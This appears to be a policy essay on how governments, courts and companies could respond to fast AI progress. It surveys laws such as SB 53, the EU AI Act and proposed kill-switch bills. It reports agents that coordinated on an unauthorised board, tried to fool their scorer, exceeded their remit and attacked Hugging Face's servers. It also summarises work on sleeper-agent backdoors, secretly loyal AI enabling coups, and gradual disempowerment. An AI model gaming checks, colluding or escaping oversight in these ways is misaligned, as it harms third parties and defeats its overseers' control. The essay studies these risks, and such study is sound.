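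Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon, sue it and win one of its two cases. A Chinese founder has no comparable way to resist the Party leadership, so a Chinese order to hand over a model would probably take effect much sooner than a US one. But Party control doesn't make officials understand the research, and they depend on what engineers and managers tell them. A manager who fears punishment may delay bad news. If someone told Xi why a training run should be stopped, he could probably stop it faster than a US president could.

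Access to chips also limits what any Chinese decision-maker can do. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He has an interest in saying so, since he was defending the administration's chip policy. If he is right, the US officials who grant export licences have some power over the size of Chinese training runs.

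### The US–China dialogue

An agreement to slow down would need both Trump and Xi. At a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Four days after the announcement, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*).

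Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed what those would be, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same interview he also described the agreement as covering "major" military operations. The first version would apply to a drone choosing a single target, while the second might apply only to the order to start a campaign.

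Outsiders can't check which version the leaders meant, because no written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* says the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. By contrast, the White House's published account of the November 2024 meeting between Biden and Xi included their agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

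Even a precise rule might leave the human with little to decide. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on a machine's recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions stay with humans. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds has formal authority over the attack, but the system is largely making the decision.

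Still, a company that pauses has to worry about foreign rivals, and only the two leaders can negotiate with the states those rivals answer to. The incident channel is a modest start, since it might stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. But a president can only warn Beijing about incidents he knows of, and even OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

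## Could legislators and regulators act in time?

A legislature that started work only when AI research began to accelerate would probably finish too late, as sceptics argue. But legislators can act early by creating standing powers for officials to use later. They can also create duties that apply as soon as a company meets a set condition, such as having a dangerous incident or using a certain amount of computing power.

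Legislators who act early have to describe events that nobody has seen yet. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, calls this an evidence dilemma. A law passed too soon may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for evidence may leave society exposed. California's approach is to require companies to disclose how they manage their risks, then use what it learns to write better laws. This works only if companies make the disclosures while there is still time to write the next law.

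### One rule, before and during a crisis

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires AI companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The requirement took effect in January 2026, so legislators did not have to draft or pass one when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July.

Congress had no such rule. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would set the same 15-day deadline for reports to the Department of Homeland Security and let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee on 26 November, 18 weeks later. Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended in early January. The department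 would then have 90 days to write the rules, so they might not exist until April 2027, almost nine months after the attack.

California acted early and was far ahead, but its rule did not require the attack to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The law's wording largely explains this. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control among the dangers the law treats as catastrophic risks. But a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can also be reportable, but not if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

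The bill written during the crisis has a similar gap, and would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

A broader rule could have been in force by then. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to be able to shut down their models and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Those incidents included a model acting in a way that no user had requested and that made a catastrophe more likely. That definition would arguably have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have chosen the original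 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Newsom has since moved towards Wiener's position. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a September order that revived parts of the vetoed bill. On 18 November he released recommendations for a state shutdown power and a 48-hour reporting deadline. These recommendations still need legislation. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue it quickly when he takes office in January.

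Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's limits, arguing that disclosure leaves companies free to experiment and lets lawmakers base rules on demonstrated risks. The Hugging Face attack weakens this argument, because it demonstrated a risk and the law did not require anyone to report it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that even OpenAI now wants the state to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

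### What the laws cover

The table compares the main laws that officials can use, or soon will be able to use, without going back to a legislature.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Strictest duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, answer the Commission's requests | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | Probably covered, with less detailed reporting |
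| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Covered by confidential quarterly risk summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Similar, plus registration with the state and a 72-hour reporting deadline | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 | Covered by similar summaries |

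Illinois has followed California's model with its own law, SB 315. Newsom signed two other California laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The November recommendations would make independent testing compulsory, which suggests that these two laws do not yet require frontier companies to undergo it.

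For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. California's fine would hardly deter a company that expected to gain months of lead by hiding an incident, though the publicity might. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. California has no power to shut down a model immediately, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes.

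SB 53 also leaves the content of a company's safety framework largely to the company. The California Assembly's analysis says the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company's commitments can therefore be strict or minimal, depending on how cautious it is.

The column on internal deployment matters most for an intelligence explosion. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the three laws with a federal proposal. It argues that the EU's Act can cover a company that puts an AI system to work for its "own use", and that the exemption for systems built solely for scientific research should not extend to systems that speed up commercial AI development. Even so, a company must give the EU a detailed report on a model only when it places the model on the market. For a purely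 internal model, officials mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

Laws in California and New York explicitly mention developers' internal use of AI models. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of that use and send the state a summary every quarter. They must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". The states don't receive the underlying test results and have no independent way to verify the summaries.

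Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then changes it every day in February with more training and new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, yet the company may have judged each change too small to disclose. A quarterly summary would eventually cover the new system, but if the explosion lasted only a few months, much of it could be over by then.

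Regulators also need to know what to ask for. Under the federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Department of Energy could demand a company's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But the bill's ban on deployment without compliance applies only when a system leaves the company, and officials would have trouble requesting a model they don't know exists. New York's register partly helps because it identifies the developers, but it won't show what their systems are doing inside the company.

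### How regulators have used their powers

The European Commission has had the quickest start, although legislators had first spent years on the AI Act. The Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent companies the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

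EU officials took longer to investigate the attacks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, convened a panel of scientific experts on 9 October, and by the middle of the month the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. On 6 November it also asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which of them were in Europe. Virkkunen described these requests as the first step and said formal investigations were possible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

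The Commission may also have to defend its authority in court. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official took the view that the exemption ends if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If the courts accept this, the Commission can act after an escape, but it would still have little power over a model that stayed in its test environment and quietly sped up the company's research.

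American officials have relied on older and broader powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a decades-old ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It can demand documents and testimony, and take action against a company that misled customers about safety, but it cannot require a licence for a training run. The law is general enough to cover AI agents even if nobody foresaw them when writing it. However, the FTC would have to show that a company's conduct was unfair or deceptive, which is difficult if the company kept quiet about a risky experiment and nobody outside was harmed.

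California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November to hold it responsible for its agents' cyberattacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Three months earlier, the state had found that its AI law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Once there is a victim, general laws can evidently cover conduct that a specialised law does not. But they usually apply only after the harm has happened, and regulators who want to prevent harm need to learn of the danger beforehand.

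### The Medicare case

A government may not learn of an AI incident until months after it happens. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents gained access to a system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI became aware of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. At least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew of the incident, even if it found out as early as 1 August. Deadlines like SB 53's run from the day a company discovers an incident. A 48-hour rule might have saved between one and five weeks, but the government would still have waited more than six weeks. To shorten the delay before discovery, a law would have to make companies monitor their agents well enough to notice such incidents themselves.

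The Commission has the same problem. Companies have sent it incident reports, but Virkkunen told ECO that she lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic found three intrusions into other organisations only after reviewing more than 140,000 evaluation runs. A regulator would have needed Anthropic's records to do the same search.

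Victims can sometimes raise the alarm instead. Hugging Face did so after stopping the intrusion on its own, according to KQED. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical incidents. But a victim may not recognise the attacker as an AI system or know who built it, and faster research inside a company may have no victim until its results are in use.

### Evaluators who can't give orders

Outside evaluators can find some of what regulators miss. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models by agreement with the companies, as METR does. None of them can order a company to hand over a model, fix a flaw or stop a training run.

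Evaluators' influence comes from what they know. Officials who can't judge a model will tend to follow an evaluator's assessment, which gives the evaluator real authority over the decision. A written warning also makes it harder for executives to tell a court or their board that they didn't know about a danger. Publishing the warning adds pressure from customers and investors, but the evaluator's agreement with the company may limit what the evaluator can publish.

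Evaluators who depend on a company's consent have a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. California's November recommendations try to reduce this pressure by having the state license evaluators and receive their unredacted findings, and by letting it assign evaluators to companies. If the legislature agrees, a company could no longer replace a critical evaluator with another of its choosing.

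Embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, can watch internal deployment as it happens, whereas a test just before release may come months after the company started using the model internally. But embedded evaluators who see researchers remove a safeguard can only object and report it to whoever their agreement with the company allows. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also work inside nuclear plants, with real-time access to monitoring data, but their agency can order a reactor to shut down.

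Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider something closer to the nuclear model. Governments would require AI companies to give officials and outside auditors standardized reports on how much of their research AI does and how quickly their algorithms are improving. Companies would also report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. This would help outsiders estimate whether an explosion was likely. Further reports would cover how companies oversee their AI systems and what incidents those systems cause.

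Reports on the pace of AI research could reveal an intelligence explosion that began without any incident, which incident reports would miss. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not specify which indicators to report. California's recommendations would fill part of this gap by requiring companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors. California would then have grounds to act before anyone had been harmed, though it would still depend on the companies for the figures.

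For this reason, Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could require independent evaluations before internal deployment, or place auditors or supervisors inside certain companies. The heaviest duties would fall on companies at the frontier of automated research or above some threshold of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote the paper, so some of the people these rules would affect think they deserve serious consideration, though their co-authorship doesn't commit either company to accepting them.

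Governments would also need people who can understand the auditors' findings, and would have to compete with the companies to hire them. One person who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic and a third joined OpenAI.

Pre-release testing by the US government is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June asked agencies to develop a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which would require companies to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency for 30 days before deployment, with a possible 30-day extension.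 Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

A company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model, but it could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. This would protect companies from a slow or obstructive government, but an overloaded agency would lose its veto just when models were arriving fastest.

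### What the elections changed

Congress moved slowly on AI in 2026 despite its interest. House committees approved 11 AI bills between the start of the summer and mid-September, but none had reached the House floor by then, according to Saxena. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the Senate then left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

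In November the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. One exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That gives the new majority a reason to act, but Trump can veto its bills. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Under the Senate's usual rules, they would need four Republicans even to bring most bills to a vote.

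Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September. From January, Democratic committee chairs can demand documents and testimony from companies and officials. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats intend to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A company that refuses a subpoena can drag out the dispute in court, and Congress relies on the Justice Department to prosecute those who defy subpoenas. Still, a chief executive who expects to testify under oath has more reason to keep records and fix problems beforehand.

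Committees also compete with one another. Some incoming chairs lobbied against a special House panel on AI because they wanted to protect their jurisdictions. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction. It could tell Congress within days what had gone wrong, but it cannot compel anyone to speak to it.

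### Who may regulate: Washington or the states?

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so the states have written most of the American rules. A federal law might override these rules, which lawyers call pre-emption. The AI industry wants a single national standard because differing state rules are expensive to follow. Supporters of state laws fear that a federal law would override them and put little in their place.

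Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement saying that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

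None of these federal moves created a statute, but federal pressure can lead a state to weaken its own law without a statute or a court victory. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker version before any court had ruled, though the lawsuits may not have been the only reason.

Much now depends on the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on the most capable AI systems. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits and risk disclosure. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the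 changes by the end of November.

A ban on new state rules would prevent the fastest legislatures from correcting their mistakes. California discovered in August that its reporting rule was too narrow, and could fix it in 2027. An earlier draft of the federal bill would have overridden state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If an intelligence explosion took months, a three-year ban could outlast it.

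State governors from both parties have proposed that Washington handle AI risks of national and international scope while states keep their authority to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. This division seems sensible because no state can negotiate with China or oversee data centres across the country, but it would leave an intelligence explosion to federal officials, who have few standing powers over AI research. If states stepped back before Congress acted, even the quarterly summaries could disappear.

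### What can a court stop?

A court can order a company to stop a particular act, or forbid an official to enforce an unlawful order, but it can't look for dangerous training runs itself. Somebody has to bring a case, and in US federal court private plaintiffs must show that the act has harmed them or is about to. A citizen who merely fears superintelligence would probably fail this test. A state attorney general or a company whose systems had been attacked would have a better chance.

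A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, but an order issued without hearing the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days. A preliminary injunction can last until the trial, but usually takes weeks or months to obtain. When Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952, a judge heard the companies' request for a restraining order the next day and refused it. Another judge granted an injunction three weeks after the seizure, and the Supreme Court upheld it five weeks later.

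A judge who had to decide within hours whether to stop a training run would depend heavily on the company's experts. The order would cover only the conduct the plaintiff had identified, so the company might be able to continue similar work under a different description. An order would be easier to enforce if it required something visible, such as withdrawing a product.

California's proposal would let officials order an immediate shutdown without first going to court if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The company would then have to ask a judge to suspend the order, and the model would stay off while the judge considered the request. The state could gain a few days this way even if its order later proved unlawful, but an official who misused the power could also hold back a safe model for that long.

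## Would AI systems hold power, or strengthen whoever commands them?

In 2026, an AI system mostly adds to the power of the person who gives it instructions, and somebody can nearly always carry out an order to shut it down. But people can leave so much judgement to a system that their instructions hardly matter, and a system can do things nobody asked it to do.

AI could play any of four roles when a company chooses which experiments get its chips. If AI is a tool, it runs the experiments that the head of research picks. If it is an adviser, it ranks the proposals and she approves nearly everything at the top of the list. If it is a delegate, it has its own share of the chips and decides what to run on them. If it is an actor outside human control, it uses chips nobody gave it, or keeps working after she tells it to stop.

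| Situation | Power the system has | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | None of its own; it is an input that strengthens whoever controls access to it | Its output changes when the user's choices change |
| Adviser | Real authority, and control of the agenda when it leaves options off the list | People approve bad recommendations planted as a test |
| Delegate | A limited formal authority that a person has lent it | It acts without approval, keeps to its remit and stops when someone withdraws the remit |
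| Actor outside human control | Control of inputs, such as chips or passwords, to which it has no right | It exceeds its remit, hides what it does or ignores an order to stop |

An adviser's power is the hardest to detect, because a high approval rate is weak evidence of it. Dahl's measure of power compares how likely a decision is with and without the adviser's recommendation. Suppose the head of research approves 98% of the experiments that the system recommends. If she would have approved 95% of them anyway, the system's power over her approvals is only 0.03. If she would have approved 40%, it is 0.58. A company could find out which is true by hiding the recommendations from her for a random sample of proposals. Companies' published figures instead measure how much work AI does, which is easier to count.

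### How far has delegation gone?

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's AI research on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In roughly another two-thirds of the work, it did large parts of a task under close human direction.

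Campbell (2026) notes in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous (AL5). At AL5, a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and test and deploy the solution. At AL4, a system leads the work but a person still chooses the task, so its delegated authority is narrow.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Decisions people make in conversation may leave no record, so the index could understate the human share. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A modest bias could not explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but the exact level in August is uncertain.

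OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often the company's agents needed human help with tasks its researchers gave them. Among successful tasks that would take a skilled person an estimated four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier made these judgements, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear. The finding shows that people are still needed, but also that agents completed a large minority of these tasks without help. The count doesn't distinguish small hints from help that kept a task from failing.

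People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. But by mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This saves everyone time, but a team that no longer sees the failures may slowly lose its ability to judge the agents' explanations of them.

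Supervision depends on AI as well. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. According to Mint, an automated monitor checked every action before the agent took it and blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. Human reviewers can change the monitor's rules at any time, but software largely determines which transcripts they see.

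### The Hugging Face attack

The best-documented case of AI systems acting outside their remit is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying it and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, and some had tasks that were impossible by mistake. On 8 July, one of the agents with an impossible task set up an unauthorised message board, and more than 50 others joined within hours. Roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through the board in all, and the group had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

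The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers, so they looked for ways to mislead it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face and gained unauthorised access to its servers. METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. They had little reason to steal the answers, since they already had them.

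They also seemed to want to help one another. Some agents risked failing their own task to collect information for the group, occasionally after others had pressed them to. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. Yet of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. At least one judged it malicious and declined. One of the most active agents sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, although nobody had put it in charge. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

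This evidence is unusually good, but it has limits. A model's written reasoning may not reveal everything that drives its behaviour. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on the questions with the investigators and could redact non-public information, though METR reports no important redactions beyond those it marked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary under the same title that the agents under investigation only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their attempts to falsify records were aimed at the scorer.

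For a few days these agents had real power over another company's servers, but it did not last, because they depended on computing power that OpenAI supplied. Around the start of 12 July, many of their runs ended at the same moment, including those of every central coordinator that the investigators had identified, and the attack faded. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service on which it trained its models, and it later paused some training. The agents also had little reason to keep the servers, since they were trying to get a pass mark. By 13 July, they had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

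Less reassuringly, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The investigation covered neither. The group's work also continued after its members were gone. The agent that founded the board passed its research to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, which went on to coordinate hundreds of others.

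To hold power for longer, such a group would need computing power that nobody could take away, or influence over later models. Chan and colleagues describe both dangers. Misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what people intended, could "poison" the development of their successors. More capable ones might also survive outside their developer's infrastructure as networks that are hard to contain, and ending a run would then not stop them.

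### Coups with fewer accomplices

AI systems that obey their users perfectly could still upset the balance of power between people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. The report, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try.

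Even dictators now need other people to fight, administer the state and keep the economy running. These people can refuse. If AI could do all their work, a leader could replace anyone who refused, and strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force. The authors identify three things that would raise the risk:

- singular loyalty, where AI systems in the army or government openly obey one leader;
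- secret loyalty, where systems appear to serve the public but covertly serve one person;
- exclusive access, where a few people keep the most capable systems for planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design to themselves.

Leaders need accomplices, but they may need fewer than this suggests. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Since a small unit's refusal can decide the outcome, a future plotter might need to automate only the unit most likely to refuse.

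The authors accept that replacing those accomplices with AI labour would take capabilities well beyond those of 2026. They focus on AI systems that surpass top human experts, and on robots that can fully replace soldiers. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 an hour after mass production. But workers would first have to build the factories, the robots and the power supply, and during those years they could refuse too. The argument about robots therefore fits an intelligence explosion that spreads over a decade better than one that lasts months. AI that can carry out cyberattacks or plan political strategy needs only software and could arrive much sooner. The authors also suggest that plotters could hack robots an army already has, though the army would need to have bought a lot of them.

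The authors don't expect AI systems to be unconditionally loyal to their leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow laws and ethical norms. But they worry about haste and vague instructions. In one of their scenarios, a government rushes to buy military robots during a crisis with a rival power. The robots learn to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has decided which takes priority. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that officials will put pressure on a supplier whose model refuses their requests. However, those officials asked for "all lawful use", which is very different from personal loyalty to a president.

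Secret loyalty would be harder to resist, because nobody would know about it. In one hypothetical example, a chief executive who has replaced most of her staff with AI orders it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to her. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, until it reaches systems that the army buys. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that a model can keep a hidden behaviour through standard safety training. The models in the study wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour is much simpler than loyalty to a person across many situations and several generations of models.

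A company that can't keep its AI agents confined to a test environment may also be unable to give them a reliable secret loyalty. A partial answer is that a leader might try anyway, and a coup could succeed with systems that only pretended to be loyal and then took power for themselves.

One recommendation is that armies buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of selling compromised systems. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that the whole force is compromised. With three equal suppliers, that chance falls to about 0.01%, but the chance that at least a third of the force is compromised rises to about 14%. Since a fraction of an army can be enough for a coup, the extra suppliers help only if the rest of the force would resist.

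Exclusive access seems the most plausible of the three dangers in an explosion that lasts months, because a company only has to keep its best model to itself, without needing robots or sabotage. Chan and colleagues point out that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. Close competitors would help preserve that condition. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by four months. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

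A leader who is close to seizing power might remove the safeguards. The authors concede this for many of their proposals, but reply that one person can't abolish government oversight alone, and that a leader may never consider a coup unless an opportunity arises. They also think that powerful people have a selfish reason to support safeguards now, since none of them can be sure of winning.

### Losing control without a seizure

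People could lose their influence even if nobody tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human work. Firms need employees and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to care what people want. Similarly, states that live on oil revenue often depend less on taxes and are less answerable to their citizens.

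The changes could reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of their money from AI labour could lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made media could make those laws seem normal. Elections, boards and courts would still exist, and people would still sign the decisions. As in the adviser situation, but across a whole society, humans would keep formal authority while losing real authority. An official who has to decide on 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, so she can reject any of them but doesn't have time to work out which ones she should.

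One objection is that AI systems which truly served their owners would warn them that they were losing control. But the owners might carry on despite the warning. A company that went back to slower human decisions could lose its customers to one that didn't, and a general might fear losing to a rival army for the same reason. Warnings help much more when competitors can agree to stop together.

Political influence also may not depend on work as closely as the argument requires. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and they might have less influence if hardly anyone worked. There is no close precedent for a society in which most people contribute neither labour nor military service but still control the state.

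Gradual disempowerment would probably take years, because whole economies would have to adopt AI, but it could happen much faster inside a frontier company. A useful sign would be how long an organisation needs before it can manage without a system. The Pentagon, for example, gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. The right to switch off a system gives an organisation very little control if it can't function without that system.

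### Can a system's refusal be a check?

If people's ability to refuse orders limits leaders now, developers could try to build the same ability into the AI systems that replace those people. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent would be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law, unlike what the paper calls "AI henchmen", which would break the law on their user's orders. Current models can read and apply laws in ordinary language, so the laws would not have to be translated into computer code, as earlier writers had imagined.

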